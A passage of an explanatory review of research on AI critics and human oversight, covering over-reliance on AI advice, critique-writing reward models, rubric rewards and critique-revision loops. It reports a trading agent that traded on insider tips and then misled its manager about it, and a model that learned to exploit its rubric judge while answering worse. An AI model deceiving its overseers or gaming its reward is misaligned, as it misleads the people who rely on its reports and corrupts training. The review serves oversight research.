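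The boundary between harmful and harmless help is less sharp than the table suggests. One of the forms marked "no clear change" lowered people's accuracy on cases the AI got wrong almost as much as the verdict with confidence did, and the drop only just missed statistical significance. It is safer to say that the harm grew as the AI's conclusion became more prominent and better argued than that it began at a particular row.

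The harm occurred even though the tutorial warned participants that the AI was still learning and could make mistakes, and a note above the AI's output warned that the information could be misleading. Every assisted group saw these warnings, so the experiment can't show whether they reduced the harm.

Paying people for accuracy didn't remove the problem either. In a further test, participants could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences that the AI had got wrong, unassisted participants were right 67.1% of the time with this bonus and 61.4% without it. But participants who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted participants with the same bonus.

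### Practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of participants, many of whom had by then done more fact-checking. Unassisted individuals now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3%.

The quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so we would see the same drop if people had copied its verdict on about 30% of them, regardless of whether it was right. People had become better than the AI at judging these sentences, so relying on its verdicts was more likely to lower their accuracy.

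The study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from having people who could see the quotes judge the low-confidence sentences while the AI judged the rest. The researchers compared this with the 89.3% from unassisted people, but the unassisted ratings came from the first round, and the group with quotes came from a later round that was open to people who had taken part before. In the final round, with experienced participants in both groups, the figures were 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without, so much of the apparent gain from the quotes was probably due to practice. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the combined figures slightly.

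Labelers gain experience over months of working with a critic, so a form of help that tests well with newcomers could later do harm. A fact-checker built on a current model would also be right more often than an older one, which would make its advice more valuable but its remaining errors harder to notice.

### Two candidate answers instead of one

Rishub Jain later led two follow-up projects with other collaborators. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception by AI systems. On the main test set, GPT‑5‑mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%.

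The team then picked the questions where the model's confidence was lowest and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, beating the model's own 37.7% by less than one question. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller improvement could be chance. About two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions the model had got right.

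Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It doesn't meet DeepMind's stricter definition, because people did no worse with the model's help than alone on questions the model got wrong. Their accuracy may have had little room to fall, since unassisted people got most of these questions wrong. But a second suggestion rarely enabled people to reject a wrong first one. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

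Suggestions were most useful when they made checking easier, for example by narrowing a long text down to one hypothesis or by offering a nearly correct answer that people could fix. A good critique similarly makes checking easier when it points to a particular line.

### When people stop correcting the model

The second follow-up is larger and closer to the work of overseeing an AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, participants judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

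In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short rationale but not the model's confidence. In another, Gemini 3 Flash broke the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it had high confidence in and left the rest to the person. The table compares people with and without each form of help.

| Form of help | All items | Items that the model got wrong | Items that the model got right |
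|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed. But of the roughly 1,370 items that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered wrongly on its own, people without help got about 500 right, while people who saw its candidate answers got only about 280 right. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, where the right answer was to refuse, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions. People became more accurate on the safe plans.

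These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies over a month and have no record that participants were randomly assigned to them. For some datasets, only about a dozen people made all the unassisted judgments, so a few careful ones could shift the result. The researchers also had to correct two imbalances in their data. On one set of questions, the unassisted group had more than twice as many votes per question as the groups with help, which made its majority answer more reliable. On another set, their software had silently dropped a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format.

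The split is also looser than DeepMind's. It is based on whether the model got the item right in a separate test, not on whether the advice a given person saw was right. For two of the datasets, the model could search the web in that test but not when it was helping people. This may partly explain why the candidate answers lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points. Still, accuracy fell similarly with both forms of help on the items the model got wrong, and DeepMind found the same pattern with separate groups drawn from one pool.

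In one case, people went along with the model despite doubting it. A trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then reported to its manager that it had considered the tips in its decision but had not acted on them directly. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive because it disclosed the tips, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. The model wrote in its leading candidate that the message "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade". All three people who saw this called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the people without help.

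### Would people treat critiques the same way?

None of these studies used a critic, so any conclusion about critics is an inference. Participants saw verdicts, quotes, candidate answers or smaller questions from models that had not been trained to find flaws.

Some of the rationales that Shi and colleagues showed people were effectively critiques. In one item, a user asked whether studies had found that music can have bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, and one ended by asking whether they matched what the user had seen in a movie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected that "the closing questions about a movie seem out of place without prior context." The original user had preferred the reply that mentioned the movie, and so did the three people who judged without help. All three who read the objection chose the other reply. Nobody could check the objection, because the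 dataset had left out the earlier conversation, where the movie had presumably come up. Shi and colleagues caution that, because this context was missing, the change doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

A critique such as "This check is insecure because users can create a directory with a similar name" contains a conclusion and an argument for it. This also makes it more like the most harmful of the forms DeepMind tested than the harmless one. The DeepMind results suggest that labelers would follow such critiques too often when they are false.

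But a labeler can sometimes test a critique of code by running the code, which is easier than testing a verdict about a sentence. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts could do that, and they removed some of the critic's false alarms. They also had far longer than DeepMind's participants, who took about four minutes per sentence with help. So experienced people with time and a way to check may resist false claims better than the fact-checking figures imply. A labeler who is paid by the task and can't run the code is in a position closer to that of DeepMind's participants.

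Training could lead people to trust a critic too much. A critic trained to get high ratings from labelers has a direct incentive to sound convincing, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic had an incentive to write at length. DeepMind's fact-checker instead learned by imitating human fact-checks, although the researchers used a reward model's scores to pick which of its outputs to show.

An interface can hide a fact-checker's mistaken verdict that a sentence is accurate, but a critic that overlooks a bug leaves no comment about it, so there is no verdict to hide. The programmers studied by Tufano and colleagues overlooked most of the issues that ChatGPT had missed. If they did so because they relied too much on ChatGPT, hiding verdicts would not have helped them.

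Breaking a task into parts can hide a flaw in a similar way. When Xu and colleagues had GPT‑5‑mini split up conversations in which an AI might be behaving deceptively, it produced questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. People's accuracy on the three deception datasets didn't improve. A critic that comments on every detail of a long transcript could also hide flaws from labelers.

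### Evidence without a verdict

For code, a critic could offer a failing input, like the ones Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded, instead of a written claim. For the file-access function, it would show the path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" and the contents of the file that the function returned, and the labeler would decide whether this matters. If a program runs the input first and the claim is false, the file won't open and the labeler won't see the comment.

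Other flaws are harder to present neutrally. Highlighting a sentence in an essay already implies that something is wrong with it, whereas the quotes in DeepMind's experiment could support a claim or contradict it. Omissions are harder still. The critic could show the passage where we learn that the story is set in a video game, but a labeler would have to notice that the summary leaves this out.

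Withholding the conclusion can also lead people to miss a right answer. Shi and colleagues asked participants to name a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was right, but participants saw only its smaller questions with some answers filled in. The three participants each started from a different fact and named a different wrong director. Working alone, one person in three had found the right one.

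Reading evidence also takes time. Every form of help in the DeepMind study slowed people down, and search results alone slowed them the most.

### Opposing cases

Showing the other side can also weaken a one-sided argument. DeepMind tested this by giving participants two complete fact-checks, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. People didn't over-rely on either. But their accuracy, 64.9%, was the lowest of any group, although the difference from working alone could be chance. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the material. It was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

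The three candidate answers in the later study can be seen as a shorter version of the same idea, but they did not protect people from the model's mistakes. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one test of deception and 16% on the test of preferred replies. Participants couldn't see the ranking, but the wording may have revealed it. In one case, the model's top candidate described an assistant's message as "truthful", while the correct one began "one could argue". A critic meant to present both sides would need to argue each as well as it can, and the labeler would need time to read both.

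### Judging before seeing the critique

Labelers who commit to a judgment before seeing the critique can't take that judgment from the critic. Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both cite Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who studied ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as requiring an initial decision. Neither Jain's team nor Shi's tested this remedy, so its effect on people's trust in critics is unknown.

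Tufano and colleagues suggested that labelers fully review an answer before seeing the critique. Asking them first for only a quick rating and a sentence of explanation would take less time, but it would probably protect them less from trusting the critic too much, since someone who has only skimmed an answer has little reason to hold on to their view. However, a labeler who has studied the answer closely might defend a wrong rating against a correct critique, which is under-reliance.

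Developers could also use the method to measure over-reliance directly. They could count how many ratings change from right to wrong after the critique, and how many change from wrong to right, on answers with planted bugs and answers known to be sound. This needs no separate group of unassisted labelers, so it avoids comparing different people.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Routing by confidence sends a person only the items the AI is unsure about, which avoids over-reliance on the rest. This works only if people do better than the AI on the items where its confidence is low. They did with DeepMind's fact-checker, whose confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. Even so, more than half of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 125, were on sentences the system never sent to a person. The other 111 or so were among the 280 uncertain sentences.

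The follow-ups found much smaller gains. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the best routing rule beat the AI alone by 0.4 points, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence didn't distinguish those questions from the rest. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

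Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement. On 12.7% of all items, people without help were right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. For each one, they picked the best rule for choosing between the person and the model after seeing the results. Even then, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

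People can trust a critic too much when it repeats the same mistake every time, because the consistency looks like confidence. On unsafe household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted 39 tasks in all five of its attempts when people would have refused them, and the rule for choosing which decisions to send to people kept the model's answers. A rule that used a fixed cut-off on Gemini's confidence sent only 54 of 3,163 items to people, who made 15 of the 418 corrections they could have made.

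Routing also didn't undo the harm from showing people the candidate answers. On items that the model got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate when people had seen the candidates than when they had worked alone. People who had worked through the smaller questions reported higher confidence, so the routing rule chose their answers more often.

A second model would have been a poor substitute for the unassisted person. The two models' errors correlated more with each other (0.60) than with the errors of people working alone (0.41). The people were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors than Gemini did.

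## How do critiques change the labels and rewards used in training?

A critique can affect what an assistant learns in three ways. A labeler can read it before rating an answer, it can prompt people to recheck an existing rating, or a reward model can write it before giving a score. In the first two cases a person still decides the label, but when a reward model writes the critique, it's possible that nobody reads it.

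### When labelers read the critique first

If labelers choose answer y over answer y′ a share s of the time, the difference in reward that best fits their choices is

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose labelers compare two "/safedir" solutions, a safe one and a flawed one that uses startswith(). Labelers who notice the flaw always choose the safe solution, and the rest choose it only 40% of the time because it is longer. If a share n of labelers notice the flaw, labelers choose the safe solution in a share n + 0.4(1 − n) of the comparisons.

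| Labelers who notice the flaw | Labelers who choose the safe solution | Reward lead of the safe solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 70% | 82% | 1.52 |

The lead turns positive once more than one in six labelers notice the flaw. A critic can therefore reverse what the assistant learns about a flaw that hardly any labelers would spot on their own. If many labelers already spot the flaw, the critic only reinforces what the assistant would have learned anyway.

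False alarms can also change what the assistant learns. In the "/safedir" review, CriticGPT objected to opening files only for reading. If it did this regularly and labelers believed it, the assistant would learn to ask for write access that the task doesn't need. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its labelers sometimes made mistakes after seeing problems the critic had invented.

### Rechecking answers that people had rated "flawless"

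McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to recheck existing ratings. CriticGPT, without its search step, wrote one critique of each answer in a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless." When a critique named a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeler gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of the tasks were not about code, although the researchers had trained CriticGPT to review code.

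The two groups of reviewers looked at different answers, so the gap between 24% and 6% doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had claimed a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. The answers the critic picked out were probably worse to begin with.

We can't tell how much of the rise from 6% to 24% came from the critic's choice of answers and how much came from reviewers reading its critiques, because the researchers didn't have people review the same answers without the critiques. For example, if reviewers without critiques would have marked down 15% of those answers, the choice of answers would explain the rise from 6% to 15%, and the critiques would explain the rest.

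If the critic's choice of answers explains most of the difference, developers could use the critic to decide which answers people should review, even if nobody reads its critiques. If reading the critiques explains most of it, either people needed them to see real flaws or the critiques convinced them of false ones. Nobody had an independent record of which answers were flawed, so some of the 24% may be good answers that lost a rating they deserved.

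We also don't know how many answers the critic flagged. If it flagged 2,000 out of 10,000, then at the reported rates, reviewing those 2,000 would lower 480 ratings, or about one for every four reviews. Having a second person review all 10,000 without critiques would lower 600 ratings, but only one for every 17 reviews. The critic would save a lot of labor but find fewer bad answers in total.

This kind of recheck can only lower ratings because it starts from answers with the top rating, so it can't correct an answer that a labeler wrongly marked down. It could also introduce a bias. If the critic raises more objections to long answers, for example, more of them will lose their top rating, and a reward model trained on the new ratings will learn to score short answers higher.

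### Reward models that write a critique before scoring

An ordinary reward model reads a question x and an answer y and produces a score in one step. Some newer ones write a critique ĉ first and then give a score that depends on it:

$$\hat c\sim p(c\mid x,y),\qquad R=r(x,y,\hat c)$$

Writing a critique lets the model work through the answer before scoring it. Because critiques vary between attempts, the model can also write several and average the resulting scores.

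A simpler method is to have another model write the critique and let the reward model read it. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) found that the benefit depended on which model wrote the critiques. Without critiques, one small reward model picked the better of two answers to reasoning questions 54.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 75.0% with critiques from GPT‑4 Turbo but fell to 43.1%, worse than guessing, with critiques from a small chat model.

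Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained a reward model to write its own critiques:

1. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote a critique of each answer in a set of preference pairs, and the reward model trained to imitate these critiques.
2. The reward model then wrote its own critique of every answer, and these replaced the larger model's critiques in the training data.
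3. Using its own critiques, the reward model trained to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. It also continued to practice writing critiques.

The second step matters because the reward model has only its own critiques to use after training. When the researchers trained it to score from the larger model's critiques instead, it did significantly worse. This also suggests that the scores depend on the critiques, since the change would not have affected a model that ignored them.

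On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, writing critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The gain was smaller when the reward models chose the best of 16 answers to each question. The chosen answers' win rate against another model's answers rose by 1.84 points with the smaller reward model and 0.89 points with the larger one.

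Even these small gains are hard to interpret, because Llama 3.1 405B chose the better answer in each training pair, wrote the first critiques, and also judged the contests. The results therefore partly measure how well the reward models learned Llama's preferences.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the need for a stronger model. Their method, Critic-RM, starts from answers that come with a preference, most of them labeled by people. It uses Llama 3.1 70B both to write the critiques and as the starting point for the reward model:

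1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer and gives the answer a grade from 1 to 10 with each critique.
2. A pair stays in the training data only if the preferred answer has the higher average grade.
3. The model either merges the ten critiques into summaries or rates them and keeps the best two.
4. The reward model trains on the data twice. The first time, it learns only to write critiques. The second time, the emphasis shifts gradually to predicting preferences.

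The schedule in the last step is a weighted sum of two losses, one for writing critiques and one for scoring answers:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{critique}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{score}}$$

The weight λ is 1 throughout the first pass and falls steadily to 0.1 during the second. Models get better at writing critiques with repeated practice on varied examples, but reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same preferences more than once.

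The second step discards pairs where the model's grades disagree with the label. Many of those labels may be wrong, and accuracy dropped when Yu and colleagues kept all the pairs. But the filter can also discard correct labels. Suppose the model wrongly treats startswith() as safe and gives the shorter "/safedir" solution a higher grade, while a careful labeler prefers the safe solution. The filter would discard that pair, which could have helped correct the model.

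The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs in which each of the five reward models gave the better answer the higher score. All five started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same preference pairs.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Reads another model's critiques | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
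| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, merged critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, best two critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 3.7% to 7.3%, but these are relative changes from two different comparisons. Critic-RM was 3.2 or 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the model that only gives scores. The 7.3% figure comes from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which had no special training for the task and was right 84.1% of the time.

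About 60% of the gain for the best version of Critic-RM came from safety questions, where the reward model often has to decide whether an assistant should have refused a request. Critiques made almost no difference on ordinary chat, where the score-only model was already nearly perfect. Critique-out-Loud beat the score-only model by 1.2 points in this comparison, while Ankner and colleagues had measured a 5.84-point gain with a different starting model and different data. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques brought the best version of Critic-RM to 91.0%.

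Yu and colleagues also used Critic-RM to choose the best of 16 answers, and its choices were better than those of the other reward models. But neither they nor Ankner's team trained an assistant on the new reward. Choosing among 16 answers gives an assistant much less opportunity to exploit a mistake in the reward model than thousands of training steps would.

### Turning human critiques into grading criteria

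Many reward models compare two answers and pick the better one. If training rewards only the choice, a lucky guess can reinforce a bad critique, and the same can happen when a critic is rewarded for its verdict. In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues therefore also reward the critique for covering points that a helper model lists.

An earlier method, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), compares the model's critique directly with a human critique. Precision is the share of the model's points that match the human critique, and recall is the share of the human's points that the model made. Suppose a labeler wrote only that startswith() accepts directories with similar names, and the model points out both this and the problem with symbolic links. The model's recall is 1 but its precision is 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.67, even though both points are correct.

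EnGRICH doesn't penalize extra points. It also makes more use of the human critiques by training the helper model on them to list points for pairs that nobody critiqued. When Li and colleagues ended the helper's training after this step, the average benchmark score fell more than when they removed any other part of the method.

To test whether the critiques themselves improved, GPT‑5.5 compared the reward model's reasons with a person's in cases where the model chose the right answer. The model's reasons largely disagreed with the person's in 25.8% of these cases without a reward for the critique, and in 17.1% with one. The overlap between the model's points and the person's was still small, with an F1 score of 19 out of 100, though some of the model's other points may have been valid ones that the person didn't mention.

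They also trained assistants against these reward models, using a small Qwen model as the starting point.

| Assistant | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained with a reward model that learned only from right choices | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained with EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use language models as judges. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer followed explicit instructions, such as a word limit, so a persuasive style doesn't help. On IFEval, the EnGRICH assistant got 12 more of the 541 prompts right than the starting model, while the other assistant got six fewer. That drop could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if the assistant had learned to get higher rewards without giving better answers.

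This is stronger evidence than results from choosing the best of 16 answers, though training lasted only 100 steps. Both reward models in the table wrote critiques, so the experiment tests whether better critiques lead to a better assistant, but it doesn't compare reward models that write critiques with ones that don't.

### Does critic-assisted labeling produce a better assistant?

The experiments above don't show whether critic-assisted labels produce a better assistant. McAleese and colleagues only assumed that they do. A direct test would have two groups of labelers compare the same answers, one group with critiques and one without. The researchers would fit a reward model to each set of labels and train an assistant against each reward model. They would then need to compare the assistants on something that neither the labelers nor the critic had judged, such as hidden tests for code.

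Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar one with a language model as the judge. Adding a critic modestly improved the judge's accuracy, but this result doesn't show how human labelers would have responded to the same arguments.

*RLTHF* (2025) compared assistants trained on different sets of labels, but it didn't use critiques. The researchers had GPT‑4o label pairs of answers and fitted a reward model to the labels. People then corrected a small, targeted set of these labels, and the improved reward model relabeled all the data. Assistants trained on the new labels beat those trained on human labels alone, with people labeling 6% or 7% of the data.

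On a dataset of conversations, an assistant trained on GPT‑4o's labels alone won 49.2% of its comparisons, while one trained on human labels won 55.7%. On a dataset of summaries, the figures were 59.2% and 60.2%. The source of the labels therefore affected the finished assistant much more on conversations than on summaries. The targeted corrections also succeeded, which gives some support to using a critic to decide which labels people should recheck.

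Better labels might still improve the assistant only slightly. In Ankner and colleagues' experiment, the reward model gained 5.84 points at judging pairs but only 0.89 points at choosing good answers. The two scales aren't the same, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that finding 50% more flaws in the data will improve the assistant by a similar proportion.

Public statements by AI companies don't settle the question either. OpenAI began bringing critics into its labeling in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published how they affected its assistants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in post-training, but we can't tell from that whether the labelers saw critiques.

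Developers have published more about rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a language model checks each answer against such a list. As *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward is usually a weighted sum:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,s_k$$

Here s_k is the answer's score on criterion k and w_k is that criterion's weight. For the "/safedir" task, one criterion might be that the function rejects directories with similar names, and another that it resolves symbolic links. A critic would have to find these problems itself, whereas a rubric lists what the judge should check, so the judge will miss any flaw that the rubric leaves out.

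The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that writes long research reports. During the last part of training, most of its reward comes from checking its reports against a set of criteria. Checking one report against every criterion with a large model would take dozens of runs, so the developers trained a smaller judge on a strong model's scores and explanations. A report gets no credit for partly meeting a criterion, which is meant to keep the system from earning reward for low-quality work.

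### How training exploits a blind spot

A critic that misses flaws at random does less harm than one that always misses the same flaw. Suppose again that labelers compare "/safedir" solutions, and that without help 30% notice the problem with similar names and 30% notice the problem with symbolic links. One critic always points out similar names and never mentions links. With its help, 80% of labelers notice the first problem, but only 10% notice the second, because they focus on the problem the critic mentions. Another critic mentions each problem half the time, so 45% of labelers notice each one.

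Using the same formula as before, we can calculate the reward lead that a safe solution gets over a solution with each flaw:

| Labelers' help | Lead over the similar-names flaw | Lead over the symbolic-links flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Critic that always misses links | 1.99 | −0.16 |
| Critic that misses flaws at random | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On average, 45% of labelers notice a flaw with either critic, up from 30% without help. But when the flaw involves symbolic links, the critic with a blind spot makes the insecure solution score higher than the safe one. Training then steers the assistant toward code that handles similar names properly but still follows links out of the directory. A critic can therefore improve the labels on average and still make the assistant worse in one respect, which is the danger McAleese and colleagues meant when they warned about new consistent biases.

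The drop from 30% to 10% is a made-up example, but Tufano and colleagues saw something similar when programmers found only about one in seven of the issues that ChatGPT's review had missed. The same thing can happen without labelers. If a reward model's critiques never mention symbolic links, its scores may not reflect them either, and averaging over 32 critiques won't help.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on rubric rewards learned to exploit its judge, which checked criteria instead of writing critiques. Two other models then graded its answers against criteria written by physicians. One, Doubao-lite, came from the same family as the training judge, and the other was DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro.

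Training lowered the score on the physicians' criteria by 8.2 points when graded by Doubao-lite, and by 28.1 points, from 54.1 to 26.0, when graded by DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro. Before training, 27.5% of the criteria were accepted as met by Doubao-lite but not by DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro. That share rose to between 44% and 46% in three separate training runs.

A constant difference in strictness between the graders could explain the 27.5% but not the increase. The model most likely learned to write answers that models in its judge's family wrongly accept. DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro also makes mistakes, but its ranking of eleven models closely matched that of a third grader, GPT‑5.6‑luna (correlation 0.84).

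Not every training run goes wrong this way. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a short 50-step run in which a small model trained on scores from Gemini 3 Flash. Its average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before declining. When GPT‑5.4‑mini graded fresh answers from before and after training, the later answers scored higher, but the result was inconclusive.

One remedy is to combine several judges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models grade each answer, and a smaller reward model trains on the median grade for each criterion. If three judges each miss a flaw 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the median misses it about 22% of the time, but if they all miss it in the same cases, the figure stays at 30%. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of the two models they tested were more similar to each other than to the errors of people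 working alone, so adding more models may help less than it would if their errors were independent.

Developers could instead have some labelers work without critiques and compare how often each group reports each type of flaw. In the example above, 30% of labelers without critiques would notice symbolic links, compared with 10% of those with critiques, which would expose the blind spot even though the critic's average looks good. But this check can't find a flaw that labelers without critiques also miss.

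## Does a critic help a model revise its answers?

A developer can also send a critique straight back to the model that wrote the answer and have it write a new one. For the "/safedir" function, the critic would point out that startswith() also accepts "/safedir_old", and the model would rewrite the check. The process can repeat until the critic approves the answer.

Developers can give the revised answers to users, which means running the critic every time someone asks a question. They can also train the answering model on the revised answers so that its first answers get better.

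### What a fair test has to rule out

A revised answer is often better than the first one, but that alone doesn't show that the critique helped. The model may have improved the answer just by looking at it again, or by having a second try. A revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. A fair test therefore needs three controls:

1. The model revises the same answer without a critique.
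2. The model spends the same amount of computing on fresh answers. A critique and a revision cost very roughly as much as two more answers, so the loop should compete with the best of three.
3. The researchers count the right answers that revision spoils as well as the wrong ones that it fixes.

The second control depends on who picks the best answer. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, three independent attempts will include a correct answer 27% of the time, but picking one at random will still give a correct answer only 10% of the time.

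Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, described the loop with two probabilities. Suppose each round fixes a wrong answer with probability f and keeps a right one right with probability k. If p is the chance that the answer is right before a round, the chance afterwards is

$$p' = kp + f(1-p)$$

After many rounds, accuracy approaches f/(1 − k + f), where f is the share of wrong answers fixed in each round and k is the share of right answers kept. In the simulations, the first answer was right 10% of the time. A strong critic (f = 0.3, k = 0.9) raises that to 36% after one round and toward 75% in the long run. A weak one (f = 0.15, k = 0.7) raises it to 20.5% and toward 33%. Spoiling right answers matters a great deal over many rounds. If the weak critic kept 90% of right answers instead of 70%, its long-run accuracy would be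 60%, even if it fixed no more wrong answers.

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score an answer on one criterion, explain the score, suggest an edit and write the revised answer. GPT‑5 judged that 73.2% of the revised answers were better than the originals on that criterion and 6.7% were worse. These figures don't show how much the suggested edit contributed, or whether improving one criterion damaged another. GPT‑5 also wrote the training examples, so it may have favored revisions that resembled its own.

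### The 2022 result against these controls

Saunders and colleagues ran most of these controls in 2022 on their summarization task. In one condition, the model wrote several critiques of its own summary and revised it using the critique it rated most helpful. In another, it wrote eight revisions without a critique and kept the one it considered least likely to be flawed. In a third, it wrote eight new summaries and chose among them in the same way. The model could keep its original summary if it rated that higher than the revision.

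Revising helped the larger models, but smaller ones improved little or not at all. The smaller models did especially badly when the researchers made them keep every revision they wrote in response to a critique.

Large models revised their summaries better with critiques than without them, but only when the model chose the best of several critiques. This method did about as well as choosing the best of eight fresh summaries, which used a similar amount of computing. The researchers were mildly surprised, because a fresh summary doesn't inherit the faults of a poor first draft. Choosing the best of eight revisions made without critiques seemed to work even better. The researchers describe all of these results as somewhat noisy.

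This may be partly because the model judges the finished summary when it picks one revision out of eight, but when it picks one critique out of eight, it still gets only one revision, which may go wrong. The critic had also learned only to imitate critiques that people had written, so its training had not rewarded critiques that led to good revisions.

### Rewarding the critic when the revision works

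*RL4F* (2023) was an early attempt to train a critic to improve another model's answers. A small critic first learned to imitate written critiques, then trained with PPO for a reward that depended on how well GPT‑3 did after reading its critique. GPT‑3 itself did not change. The PPO step needs only questions with known answers.

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to programming, where tests can check the revised program. For a problem x and a first program y′, the critic Q writes a critique c, and a fixed answering model π writes a new program y. The critic trains to make this quantity large:

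$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big],\qquad c\sim Q(\cdot\mid x,y'),\quad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y',c)$$

R(y) is 1 if the new program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Training had two stages:

1. An untrained model wrote critiques with the test results in view. For a partly working program, it saw a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The researchers then removed the test results, discarded critiques that mentioned them, and fine-tuned the critic to write the rest without that help.
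2. The critic wrote eight critiques of each program, the answering model revised the program once for each critique, and the tests decided the rewards.

The second stage used GRPO, which compares the eight critiques only with each other. If two lead to working programs, the average reward is 0.25, and after scaling, those two get about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight or none lead to working programs, the critic learns nothing from that group. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but it was unstable because the component that predicts rewards couldn't learn which critiques would help.

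The critic and the answering model both started from Qwen2.5‑Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. All figures are percentages of problems.

| Feedback on the first program | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
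| Test results, no critique | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
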